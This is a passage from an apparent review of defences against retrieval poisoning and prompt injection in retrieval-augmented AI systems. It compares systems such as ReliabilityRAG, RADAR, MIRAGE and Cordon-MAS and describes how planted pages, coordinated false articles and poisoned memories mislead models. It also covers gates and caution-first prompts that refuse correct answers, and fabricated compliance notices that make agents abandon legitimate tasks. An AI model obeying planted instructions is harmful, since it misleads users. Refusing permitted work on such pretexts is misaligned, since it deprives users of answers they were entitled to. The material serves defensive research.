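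The guarantee shrinks as the number of planted pages grows, and it disappears when they make up half of the ten. Xiang and colleagues regard this as a limit on any defence that works only from the retrieved text, because even a person could not work out the answer if honest pages with useful information did not outnumber the planted ones. Two of the five pages about the Varn Mapping Agency are honest but don't include its headquarters, so the model answers "I don't know" to both. That leaves one answer of "Eastmere" and, if the model follows the instruction page, two of "Westholt". With n at 3, μ is 0.6, so both cities pass the filter and the model has to choose between them without seeing the pages.

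Reducing pages to keywords also loses much of their content. On a test of writing short biographies, Mistral-7B's quality score fell from 78 to 65 out of 100 with the keyword version, even without any attack.

### The largest set of consistent pages

A later system avoids much of that loss by using the separate answers only to decide which pages to keep. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a procedure with four steps:

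1. The language model answers the question from each page separately, and pages that yield "I don't know" drop out.
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the system links the two pages in a graph.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages in which no two are linked, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one whose pages rank higher in the search results.
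4. The language model reads the pages in that set together and writes the final answer.

In the paper's illustration, two of five pages are corrupt, and the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie for largest. This could happen if page 4 contradicts pages 1 and 2, and page 3 contradicts page 5. The system picks {1, 2, 3} because page 3 ranks above page 5.

The pages about the agency give a worse result. Suppose the agency's own page ranks first, the wrong-city page fourth and the instruction page fifth. Pages 2 and 3 drop out. If the model obeys the instruction, the answers from pages 1, 4 and 5 are "Eastmere", "Westholt" and "Westholt", so the graph links page 1 to pages 4 and 5. The largest set of pages with no links between them is {4, 5}, so the final model reads only the two planted pages and answers "Westholt". The agency's page is excluded despite ranking first because rank is used only to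 break ties.

Small changes would produce the right answer. If an instruction detector had already removed page 5, {1} and {4} would tie, and Eastmere would win on rank. A second honest page naming Eastmere would also create a tie that Eastmere would win on rank. Comparing pages should therefore work better against an attacker who mixes methods if the pages are first screened for instructions.

Shen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the NLI model never errs and fewer than half of the relevant pages are planted, the chosen set consists of exactly the honest pages. The more realistic theorem allows errors. Let m be the number of honest pages, ε₁ the chance that the NLI model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and that:

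ε₁ < μ ÷ m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) ÷ ((1 + δ)em)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, while μ (unrelated to RobustRAG's threshold) and δ are small constants. The chance that a planted page gets into the set then shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. For 15 pages with three planted and μ at 0.25, the NLI model must wrongly separate honest pages less than about 2% of the time, but it can miss almost a quarter of the real contradictions. It can miss so many because a planted page gets into the set only if the model misses its contradictions with nearly every honest page.

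The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors are independent. That is doubtful in a real attack, since wording that hides one contradiction will probably hide others too.

In the main tests, the researchers put an instruction into one of ten pages. These are the shares of correct answers on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
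|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

In the first column, where there was no attack, the gate lowered the score by less than one percentage point, which suggests that it blocked few correct answers. On the biographies it scored 80 out of 100, against 81 for the undefended system and 61 for RobustRAG.

The tests with several planted pages are less convincing because the researchers created the honest majority themselves. Shen and colleagues found that only 31% of the retrieved texts for Natural Questions contained the right answer word for word, and 19% for TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. At those rates, only two or three of ten pages would be useful, so three or four planted pages could form the largest consistent set. To study larger attacks, the researchers replaced the texts that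 lacked the answer with rephrased copies of texts that had it. On news questions prepared this way, ReliabilityRAG was still right about 52% of the time with four of ten pages planted, twice RobustRAG's rate.

Searching every possible set takes milliseconds for 20 pages (about a million sets) and soon becomes impractical beyond that. For longer lists, the system draws small random groups of pages, answers from each group, and looks for the largest consistent set of groups. Higher-ranked pages have a better chance of selection. If planted pages hold a share η of the total weight, the chance that a group of g pages contains none of them is:

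p_clean = (1 − η)^g

When η is 0.1, a group of two pages has an 81% chance of being clean (p_clean). According to the paper, there is about a 98% chance that at least half of 20 such groups are clean.

In the experiments with 50 pages, each page had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the top four pages held 35% of the weight and the bottom 38 held 28%. An attacker would therefore gain more from capturing the top four places than the bottom 38. In a test with Mistral-7B on news questions, one planted page succeeded about 22% of the time when ranked first and 1% when ranked last. RobustRAG did better against the page in first place because it gives higher-ranked pages no extra weight.

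### Minimum cuts and a memory of earlier answers

ReliabilityRAG treats two answers as either contradictory or not. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the strength of each agreement and contradiction, and adds a memory for questions whose answers change over time.

RADAR also starts with a separate answer from each page. It gives each page i a label y_i, which is 1 if the system keeps the page and 0 if it drops it, and chooses the labels that minimise a total cost:

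E(y) = Σ_i [y_i F_i + (1 − y_i) S_i] + Σ_ij M_ij |y_i − y_j|

S_i is the penalty for dropping page i, and F_i is the penalty for keeping it. M_ij measures how strongly the answers from pages i and j support each other, so the last term penalizes keeping one of two agreeing pages and dropping the other. The system can find the exact minimum total penalty by treating the penalties as capacities in a network and finding the set of connections with the smallest total capacity that separates "keep" from "drop" when cut. This is the minimum-cut problem, for which fast algorithms have existed for decades.

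The two costs of each page depend on its centrality v_i, which is high when a page agrees with other pages that are themselves central:

S_i = v_i × exp(−i ÷ k)

F_i = Σ_j C_ij v_j ÷ Σ_j v_j (for all j other than i)

Here i is also the page's rank, and C_ij is the strength of the contradiction between two answers. In the agency example with perfect NLI scores, the two "Westholt" pages support each other and have all the centrality, while the agency's own page has none. The penalty for dropping the agency's page is therefore 0, and the penalty for keeping it is 1, the maximum. Its top rank makes no difference, because RADAR multiplies the rank factor by a centrality of zero.

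The memory treats the system's previous answer as one more page. Its cost of removal depends on π, the average support for that answer at the previous step, and L, its average support from the new pages:

S_old = πL ÷ (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

The penalty for keeping the old answer is calculated in the same way, with contradiction in place of support. Suppose "Eastmere" had support of 0.8 and contradiction of 0.1 last week, and an attack this week changes these to 0.3 and 0.6 (invented figures). The penalty is then 0.63 for removing Eastmere and 0.14 for keeping it, so the formulas favour keeping it. If the same pages are still there next week, the penalties become 0.16 and 0.69, which favours removing it. The memory can therefore protect against a brief attack, but a persistent one has the same effect as a real move to Westholt.

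On news questions whose answers don't change, RADAR with the DeepSeek model was right 75% of the time when there was no attack, the same as the undefended system. When the first of ten pages contained an attacker's instruction, RADAR and ReliabilityRAG were both right 69% of the time, but RADAR gave the attacker's answer 11% of the time, compared with 15% for ReliabilityRAG. The difference was larger on 500 questions whose answers changed over time, when the other systems read all the pages collected so far. An instruction on the first page then succeeded 43% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 18% against RADAR.

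However, InstructRAG was more accurate than RADAR on clean questions. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents bear on the question before answering. When the systems other than RADAR received only their previous answer as history, InstructRAG was right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for RADAR. With an instruction in first place, InstructRAG fell to 57% and RADAR to 64%. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer InstructRAG.

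Chen and colleagues also replaced half of the NLI scores with random ones. With the planted page in first place, accuracy fell only from 69% to 64%. They present this as evidence of robustness, but the small drop may also mean that a test with one planted page among ten is too easy to show how much the NLI scores matter.

### Agreement between sources, or no retrieval at all

A page can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so keeping or dropping the whole page is crude. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares individual sentences because its system is meant for long answers that draw on many facts.

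MIRAGE treats each sentence as a claim and pairs claims from different pages that share enough words. An NLI model decides whether the two support or contradict each other. The system also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims. Each claim c then receives a score:

s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + α × trust(c) + β × r(c)

Here n(c) is the number of claims that support claim c, trust(c) is a rough rating of its web domain, and r(c) reflects how well its page matched the question. The system adds the claims' scores to the support among them, then subtracts the contradiction among them. It removes claims one at a time as long as each removal increases this total for the claims that remain.

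The gate then examines the remaining set. It counts the supporting links E_supp, the contradicting links E_contr and the number of distinct web domains d:

r_contr = E_contr ÷ (E_supp + E_contr + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. With 18 supporting links and two contradicting ones, r_contr is 0.1. The gate passes the claims if r_contr is at or below one threshold and d is at or above another. The threshold on d is meant to ensure that several independent domains back the evidence. If either condition fails, the system discards everything it retrieved and prompts the model to answer from its own knowledge and acknowledge its uncertainty.

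The researchers tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that call for long answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to create false pages by making small changes to real ones, such as changing a year, reversing a claim or inventing a study. The scores below measure the factuality of GPT-4o-mini's answers, out of 100. Without retrieval, it scored 75.9.

| Pages supplied | Score without MIRAGE | Score with MIRAGE | Questions on which the gate passed the pages |
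|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half false | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All false | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

The gate rejected usable evidence for about one clean question in eight, but this barely affected the score because the model could often answer anyway. When every page was false, the gate blocked retrieval every time, and the score of 78.0 was close to the model's score with no pages. Much of MIRAGE's protection therefore depends on the model already knowing the answer. If the gate blocked retrieval for a question about the headquarters of a small agency, the model would probably have to guess or admit that it does not know.

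The limit on domains is also weaker than it sounds, because the formula doesn't require two domains to support the same claim. It counts the domains of all the remaining claims, so a genuine page about the agency's maps can help a false claim about its headquarters pass the gate.

### When the agreement is manufactured

All these systems rely on false pages being rare or inconsistent. Eletter and colleagues state that MIRAGE assumes true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. Their test suited that assumption because GPT-4o-mini falsified each page separately. An attacker who wants one particular answer would write pages that agree, and the researchers acknowledge that the system may rate such coordinated falsehoods as trustworthy.

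Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested coordinated articles on systems that read the news and estimate the probability of an event. They used 500 forecasting questions with known outcomes and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, a language model wrote up to ten articles that supported one outcome. The forecasting systems used small open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

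Even fair articles can change a forecast, so the researchers also ran a placebo test that added five balanced articles on the same topic. Repeating forecasts with different random choices alone moved 12% of the estimates across the 50% line. For one forecaster, the balanced articles moved 30% of the eligible forecasts from below 50% to above it, and five one-sided articles moved 74%. The difference of 44 percentage points is a better measure of the false content's effect than the full 74%.

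Lu and Zhang then tried a defence modelled on RobustRAG. Their version made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. With one planted article, 18% of the eligible forecasts crossed the line, close to the rate for random variation. With five, 52% did, because the defence typically combined only about seven forecasts and five planted articles determined the median. It still reduced the attack's effect, and it made forecasts more accurate without an attack.

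Screening for relevance did not restore a majority of genuine articles. On a scale of one to six, the forecaster's own relevance check gave planted articles an average score of 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4. A stricter check removed more genuine articles than planted ones, so the planted share rose from about four in ten to nearly three in four. A relation gate that favors pages that directly address the question could have the same effect, since an attacker can write a page that does this.

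The study did not test ReliabilityRAG, RADAR or MIRAGE, and a probability is easier to nudge than a factual answer. But the objection follows from the guarantees themselves, which all require the planted pages to be a minority.

Defenders of these systems reply that an attacker will rarely get a majority on the real web. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results, so getting several pages there at once should be difficult. Requiring the pages to come from several domains makes it harder still. This argument is reasonable for popular questions on a major search engine, where many established sites compete for the top places.

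The case for checking pages against one another is weaker where it relies on search rank or the number of domains. Xiang and colleagues refused to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it, though three of them later worked on ReliabilityRAG, which does rely on it. The ReliabilityRAG experiments don't test the argument about search engines. The researchers collected text from Google but then reordered it with a model that scores how well a text matches the question, and they placed the planted pages at fixed ranks themselves. In Lu and Zhang's study, where a similarity search ranked the planted articles, the highest-placed one ranked between third and fourth on average. Several domains don't prove several independent authors, since one attacker can register them all. Rules that require a second document before accepting an answer have the same weakness.

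Cross-checking can also reject a correct page when nobody is attacking. Suppose the agency moved to Eastmere last month and updated its own page, but three old directories still give its previous address. ReliabilityRAG would keep the directories and drop the agency's page, because the directories form the largest consistent set. RADAR would tend to do the same. MIRAGE's domain rating could favour the agency, but the researchers deliberately kept that rating too weak for one trusted source to override broad disagreement. A person would probably believe the agency, because it should know its own address.

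## The case for deciding by where a page came from

An attacker chooses every word of a planted page and can plant several pages that agree with one another. Publishing on the agency's own website is much harder. Some researchers therefore argue that a defence should rely on provenance, the record of where a text came from and who could have written it, and should limit what text from unknown authors can affect.

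A false statement may be worded no differently from a true one. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a system that stores an AI assistant's past conversations and searches them when the user asks a question. Aegis screens everything it stores, and in its strongest configuration it caught 83% of the indirect prompt injections in a standard test set. But it refused none of 360 planted memories that simply stated something false, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. The filter would have needed the correct number to reject that memory. The planted memories made up 1.2% of the collection, yet accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

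### Keeping raw pages away from the writer

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, propose that the model that writes the final answer should never read the retrieved pages. Their system divides the work among four components with different access to the evidence:

1. The extractor reads the pages and turns them into single factual claims that bear on the question. Each claim has an entity, a relation and an object, plus a note of the page it came from. The wrong-city page would yield "Varn Mapping Agency", "has headquarters in" and "Westholt".
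2. The auditor sees only the claims. It compares each one with claims from other pages and rejects those that have little support but a large effect on the answer.
3. The gate reads the claims that the auditor has certified and labels them answerable, insufficient or conflicting.
4. If the label is "answerable", the writer composes an answer from the certified claims alone.

The auditor gives each claim c a risk score:

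R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

Here S(c) is the share of other pages' claims about the same entity that agree with c, and I(c) measures how much the answer changes when the system leaves c out. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65 and certifies those at 0.45 or below. Only certified claims reach the writer. If only one page names Westholt, S is 0, so an influence of 0.8 (an invented figure) gives a score of 0.8, and the auditor rejects the claim. It would also reject "Eastmere" with the same influence if only the agency's page named it.

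The gate's prompt has its own rule against isolated claims: "If the only supporting evidence comes from a single document, classify as INSUFFICIENT." Read literally, this rule blocks a true answer that appears on only one page. In describing its prompt changes, the paper gives a softer rule that applies only when confidence in the claim is low. An early version required at least three supporting documents. Relaxing that requirement let the system answer 58% of unattacked questions, up from 32%, on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify.

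Cordon-MAS keeps the writer away from the pages because of what Yu and colleagues call the monitoring-control gap, in which a model may detect that its sources contradict each other and still repeat the false claim. They tested a prompt that told a single model to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and say "I don't know" when the pages conflicted. On SciFact and Natural Questions, the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim fell only from 34% to 24%, even though, according to the paper, the model had identified contradictions in its written reasoning. With Cordon-MAS the share was 0%. The researchers suggest that a model cannot inspect a text without being influenced by it, but they offer this as an informal explanation, not a proof.

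The evidence for the gap seems inconsistent. The paper also reports that the model given this prompt answered "I don't know" to 82% of the attacked questions. This group should not overlap with the 24%, because the scoring rules count a refusal as a rejection of the false claim, yet the two figures add up to 106%.

The main test used five question sets with about 50 questions each, and an attack in which a specially trained model writes false documents that survive retrieval and clean-up. The attacker's claim appeared as true in 2.1% of Cordon-MAS's answers, compared with 27.5% for an undefended system and 14.3% for RobustRAG. In a second sample of 100 SciFact questions, the rate was much higher, at 46.9%, compared with 65.3% without a defence. It fell to 26.5% when the auditor could also use the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim was plausible. The researchers consider this larger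 sample more reliable for SciFact, and attribute the difference mainly to its questions, which happened to retrieve more planted documents that agreed with each other.

Their tests with one component removed suggest that the auditor contributes more to the defense than the separation does. Without the auditor, 41% of answers endorsed the false claim, compared with 6% for the full system in the same test. The 41% is also worse than the undefended system's 27.5% in the main test, even though the writer still never saw a raw page. That comparison is rough because the two tests differ, but the result makes sense, since reducing a page to short claims removes its instructions and persuasive wording without correcting a false claim such as "has headquarters in Westholt".

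The auditor relies on agreement between pages, so it shares the weakness of other systems that do. When the attacker planted several documents that backed one another, false claims passed the auditor 70% of the time and got through every stage 63% of the time. Cordon-MAS records which page a claim came from but has no information about who wrote it. Yu and colleagues conclude that an auditor facing coordinated pages needs outside evidence, such as the authority of each source.

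On questions without an attack, Cordon-MAS answered 60% on average. It did worst on HotpotQA, at 40%, because the extractor reads each page separately and misses facts that follow only from two pages together. The researchers checked correctness on three of the five sets. Multiplying the first two columns below gives the third:

| Question set | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all questions | Correct without a defence |
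|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| MS MARCO | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |

Yu and colleagues report overall rates of about 49% with Cordon-MAS and 53% without it, though the undefended scores in their table average 60%. Either way, the average doesn't show the large loss on Natural Questions, the set most like the question about the agency's headquarters. Cordon-MAS also costs 2.8 times as much to run as an undefended system.

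### Deciding again without the outsiders' text

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) presents the Provenance Gate, which uses origin more directly. It protects typed decision models such as Jev when part of their input comes from outsiders, as with replies to a support ticket. The gate has the model decide again without the outsiders' comments, and does not read those comments itself.

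The researchers first showed why judging comments by their content is a poor defence. They had a language model write comments that added no facts and gave no instructions but argued for a wrong reading of the facts already there, so a filter for instructions or false facts would have found nothing to remove. In one case, two comments interpreted the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys" in a sarcastic review as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral. Such comments reversed 75 of 216 decisions that Jev had initially got right.

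The gate divides the input into the original record s₀, entries A from authorised sources and entries U from everyone else. It then returns the trusted decision:

d_T = d(M(s₀ ⊕ A, q))

Here M is the model, q is the question, ⊕ joins texts, and d turns the model's answer into a decision. If including U changes the decision, the gate ignores the change and reports it. Since U does not appear in the formula, nothing an outsider writes can alter the result. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that the application labels every entry correctly.

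Suppose the record is the agency's own page, an authorised entry announces that the agency has moved, and several forum comments say the agency is in Westholt. The gate uses the announcement and leaves out the comments. It also prompts the model to check whether an authorised entry changes the rule for deciding rather than the facts, and sends entries that do to a person.

When the researchers replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev, the gate blocked all of them. Four prompt defences, which included telling the model to disregard the comments and marking where they began and ended, blocked 41% to 57%. When the attacker could adapt to them, the prompt defences reduced successful attacks by only 24% to 38%.

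The perfect score follows from the design. The replayed attacks included no authorised entries, so the gate only had to keep the decision the model had made before the comments arrived. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues checked whether real updates still get through, using 18 records with one authorised change of fact each. The gate accepted all the changes on Jev. On kev-0.8B, the smallest model, it held back 45.5% of them because the model misclassified changes of fact as changes of rule.

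These experiments used labelled comments on benchmark items, not open web search. The gate needs a trusted record to answer from, which open search may not provide. If a search returns five pages by unknown authors, the gate removes all five as outsiders' text and leaves nothing to answer from. It also excludes an outsider's correction of a genuine mistake unless an authorised reviewer adopts the correction.

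### How a text can lose its origin

A label of origin protects the system only while it stays attached to the text. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studied agents that save notes in one session and act on them in another, and identified three ways in which an attacker can disguise an untrusted origin:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words, so the note looks like the agent's own.
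- A trusted tool repeats text that the attacker wrote.
- Several planted texts agree, which looks like independent confirmation.

All of these can happen in a system that answers from the web. A search engine, for example, is a tool the operator trusts, but it returns text from anyone. Cordon-MAS's extractor summarises pages and keeps the source page's number with each claim. A system that saved only "headquarters in Westholt" could not later trace the claim to its source.

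Louck wrote a small formal model of such an agent, with three stored items and up to two sessions, and had a program check every state it could reach. Untrusted text eventually caused an action if the gate relied on an item's content or on a history the attacker could disguise, or if the system did not record an item's origin when storing it. Louck concludes that a system must label a text's origin when it first stores the text, based on the channel through which the text arrived and never on what the text says about itself. Every summary or copy then inherits the label. An untrusted text can cause an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that particular action.

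Louck also tested the idea on eight language models. Disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored content and 47% of the time against one that tracked how each item was derived. They never succeeded against Louck's system, which still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) applies the same concern to a single long session, in which an agent condenses earlier messages to save space. Its gate accepts only the user's complete messages in their original order.

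The result applies to actions such as making a payment or sending data, and gives much weaker protection to written answers. Louck's system may still use untrusted text in an answer if it shows where the text came from, and Louck reports that such text still biased answers under every defence in the study. The user who asks about the agency could still read "Westholt", with a note that the claim comes from an untrusted page.

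### Origins on the open web

Louck's proof assumes that the first label is correct, but most web pages have no verified origin. An address identifies the domain that served a page, without establishing who wrote each part of it or who paid for it. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose inferring a source's interests from clues such as ownership, sponsorship and redirects. Two reviewers divided 200 real pages between them and rated each from 0 to 1 on its stake in the question (I), its advocacy for one side (A), how poorly it disclosed its interest (O) and how independent it appeared (P). The page's score is:

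S_page = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

The reviewers could not score 14 pages, which were missing, led to the wrong place or were only partly accessible. Of the other 186 pages, 72 scored 0.5 or more. No page received two independent ratings, so the reliability of the scores is unknown. The study also did not test whether using the scores improves answers.

The ratings sensibly depend on the question as well as the page. A manufacturer's website is a good source for a product's weight but a poor one for whether the product beats its rivals, so a single label for the publisher would be too coarse. But if any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, and Zhou and colleagues caution that a page with a low score is not necessarily safe. An anonymous attacker with no visible stake in the agency's location could get I = 0, which would give the wrong-city page a score of 0.

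An operator could instead treat every page of unknown origin as untrusted. Karunanidhi measured what a rule of that kind can cost. Aegis ranks stored texts by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question and trust in the channel. With the other terms equal, a trusted text stays ahead of an untrusted one as long as the untrusted text's advantage in similarity is smaller than:

margin = 0.7 × w_t ÷ w_s

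Here w_t and w_s are the weights for trust and similarity, and 0.7 is the difference between the two texts' trust ratings. The default weights gave a margin of 0.175. The planted memories gained 0.32 in similarity by repeating the wording of the questions, so the defence had almost no effect. Accuracy was 32% with it and 30% without it. Changing the weights raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 48%.

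Karunanidhi then used the same new weights in a test with no attack, where the correct answers had arrived through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because no memory containing an answer appeared in the search results. Aegis classifies retrieved web pages as untrusted, so a system that answers from the web would face this problem all the time. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of results that untrusted text can occupy, which would leave room for some of it, but has not tested this.

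Trusting selected websites would avoid some of that loss, but a trusted site may carry text by strangers. If the agency lets visitors comment on its contact page, an attacker can write there that the office has moved to Westholt, and a domain-wide label would give the comment the agency's authority. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can put unlabelled text into a trusted record defeats any defence based on provenance. They also ran an earlier attack that inserts sentences this way, and it reversed 57% of Jev's correct decisions. Most of these reversals relied on new facts in the inserted sentences, so some may have been reasonable given the altered record. To keep a comment from passing as the agency's own statement, the system would have to label each part of a page before merging the parts into one text.

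## The case that blocked correct answers are the larger harm

Every check added to a gate is another reason to reject a page, and most questions never come under attack. Even a gate that stops every planted page can therefore block more correct answers than it saves.

Suppose a system could correctly answer 10,000 questions, and attackers have planted pages for 20 of them. Even a perfect gate prevents at most 20 false answers. If it also makes the system abstain on 2% of the other 9,980 questions, users lose about 200 correct answers, so the gate is worth having only if a false answer does at least ten times as much harm as a missing one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of attacked questions. But 2% is not pessimistic, because Ghadamyari and Habibi's gate dropped about that share of harmless instruction pages at its more lenient threshold and far more at the stricter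 one, although losing a page does not always mean losing the answer.

An attack success rate cannot show this loss, because it covers only attacked questions and usually counts a refusal as a win for the defence. Karunanidhi therefore measures how much of a system's usefulness survives:

utility retained = accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy without an attack

For the Aegis memory system, this measure was about 35% (30% ÷ 85%) with no defence and about 56% with the heavier weight on trusted channels. It counts a question as lost whether the system gave the attacker's answer or no answer, so it includes refusals, which an attack success rate leaves out. It also treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which few operators would accept.

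Utility under attack still doesn't count the correct answers a defence blocks when nobody is attacking. With that heavier weight, Aegis lost nearly every answer whose evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel. That was an extreme case, but Karunanidhi argues that the loss should scale with the share of such evidence. If a tenth of the answers arrive through untrusted channels, the system should lose about a tenth of its correct answers.

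Some defences also cause the errors they are meant to prevent. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without a defence, and finds that defences sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where it was absent without them. The overall attack success rate does not reveal these cases if the defence prevents more such errors than it causes, because the rate still falls.

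### One gate on poisoned and clean questions

A master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tests the trade-off directly. The system in the thesis uses government guidance to answer questions about UK building standards, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. It runs on LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves passages and searches an automatically built graph of the things they mention. An official provision supplies the answer to each of the 150 questions.

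For 72 of the questions, the experiment planted five passages claiming that a conflicting rule applied. The other 78 had no planted passages. The system answered every question three times.

The gate checks the draft answer with an NLI model, which compares each sentence with the evidence it cites and labels it "entailment", "neutral", "contradiction" or "conflict" (some evidence supports the sentence and some contradicts it). Unless every sentence is supported and uncontradicted, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to check the original text. The thesis also tested a provenance filter, which ranks passages lower if their documents are missing from an official list. The accuracy figures below count a refusal as wrong.

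| Defence | Attack success rate | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| NLI gate | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Filter and NLI gate | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The NLI gate looks good only if judged by attack success alone. It reduced the number of clean questions answered correctly from 70 to 12. It did more harm than good even on the poisoned questions, where the attacker's answers fell from 34 to 10 out of 216 attempts while correct answers fell from 91 to 10. The gate prevented 24 false answers and 81 correct ones, so the critics' case against it doesn't depend on attacks being rare.

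The gate never detected a contradiction in this set of runs. Every refusal followed a "neutral" verdict, which means the NLI model could not confirm a sentence from its cited evidence. The gate stopped attacks because it refused most answers of any kind. The refusal rate may be high partly because one unconfirmed sentence blocks the whole answer. If each sentence had an independent 90% chance of passing, an eight-sentence answer would pass 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

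The provenance filter did far better, largely because the list contained every genuine document and none of the planted ones. To test an outdated list, He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the collection, left it off the list, and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was listed. The filter had kept the amendment's passages out, but their wording still reached the model through descriptions in the graph, which none of the defences inspected and which could also carry planted text. A filter that closed this gap might well have blocked the amendment completely. One variant of the filter, which used a different graph search in its consistency check, also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 32 percentage points.

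This result comes from one system with one small NLI model, and the gate judged sentences in answers, not web pages. Other gates lose much less. ReliabilityRAG, for example, lost almost no accuracy on Natural Questions when there was no attack. The thesis therefore shows how bad the trade-off can get, and that a low attack success rate does not reveal it.

### How a gate loses a plainly stated answer

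Yu and colleagues' prompt for Cordon-MAS requires a second document. A gate with this rule rejects "Eastmere" because only the agency's own page names it. Many minor facts have only one authoritative page.

Preferring claims that fit what the system already holds causes a similar problem. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a gate on the shared memory of several AI agents that debate a question. The gate favored new claims about things already in the memory. The attack had assembled its false claims from familiar names, so all of their objects were already in the memory, compared with only 53% of the objects in true claims. After three rounds of repairs, the gate rejected three of 122 false claims. In a later test, in which contradictions between claims could affect what the system retrieved, turning the gate on lowered answer quality by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1,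 because it invalidated true claims. Successful attacks rose from seven to nine, a change too small to mean much.

A single contradiction can also turn a clear answer into a "conflict", as the wrong-city page did under SURE-RAG's rule. An outdated directory could do the same without any attacker. A gate that judges pages one at a time can drop both halves of an answer that needs two pages.

Some gates lean towards refusal when the evidence is unclear. The Cordon-MAS prompt, for example, tells the gate to err towards "insufficient", which makes it more likely to block short, plain pages that imply an answer without stating it. Suppose the agency's contact page gives only its name, a street and "Eastmere". Most people would infer that the headquarters is there, but a strict classifier may label the page "neutral" because no sentence says so. The attacker, who writes with the question in mind,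 will include a sentence that states where the headquarters is. A gate that requires explicit support may therefore block more genuine pages than planted ones.

Ordinary wording can also look like an attack. The agency's page might tell visitors that they "must" book an appointment and should "ignore" older maps. Li and Liu built the NotInject test to measure this kind of over-blocking. It consists of 339 harmless sentences containing words that injection detectors look for. Karunanidhi ran several detectors on NotInject, on ordinary harmless text and on a set of indirect prompt injections:

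| Detector | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Ordinary text wrongly flagged | Indirect injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 42.8% | 3.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 4.1% | 0.4% | 67.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 3.5% | 0% | 93.2% |
| Simple word patterns | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, with Haiku | 3.5% | 0.1% | 83.2% |

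ProtectAI's detector flags about one in 25 harmless items of ordinary text, but more than two in five when harmless text contains suspicious vocabulary. An operator who tested it only on ordinary text would underestimate how often it flags harmless pages. This matters most for questions about computer security, because the best pages on that subject are full of suspicious vocabulary.

The table also offers some support for the defenders. Haiku caught more attacks than ProtectAI's detector and wrongly flagged far fewer sentences, so detection does not have to involve heavy over-blocking. Karunanidhi works for the company behind Aegis, but the comparison does not especially favor Aegis, since Haiku alone caught more indirect injections than the full Aegis pipeline. However, the NotInject items are single sentences, while a web page contains many, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

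### Attackers who want a refusal

An attacker who understands these weaknesses can try to make the system refuse. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested this on agents that use tools for office work, such as analysing and publishing documents. The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should complete with versions where it should stop.

Xiao took tasks that the agent should complete and inserted a fabricated "urgent compliance hold" into text that the agent would read. The official records did not change, and in the document-analysis tasks they still showed the document as approved. The notice included a statement that it was unvalidated and came from an unauthenticated outside source. Xiao measured the share of 51 tasks that an agent completed without the notice but not with it.

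Each agent worked under its ordinary prompt and under a "caution-first" prompt with instructions to look for any sign of risk before acting, and to stop and report if it found one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
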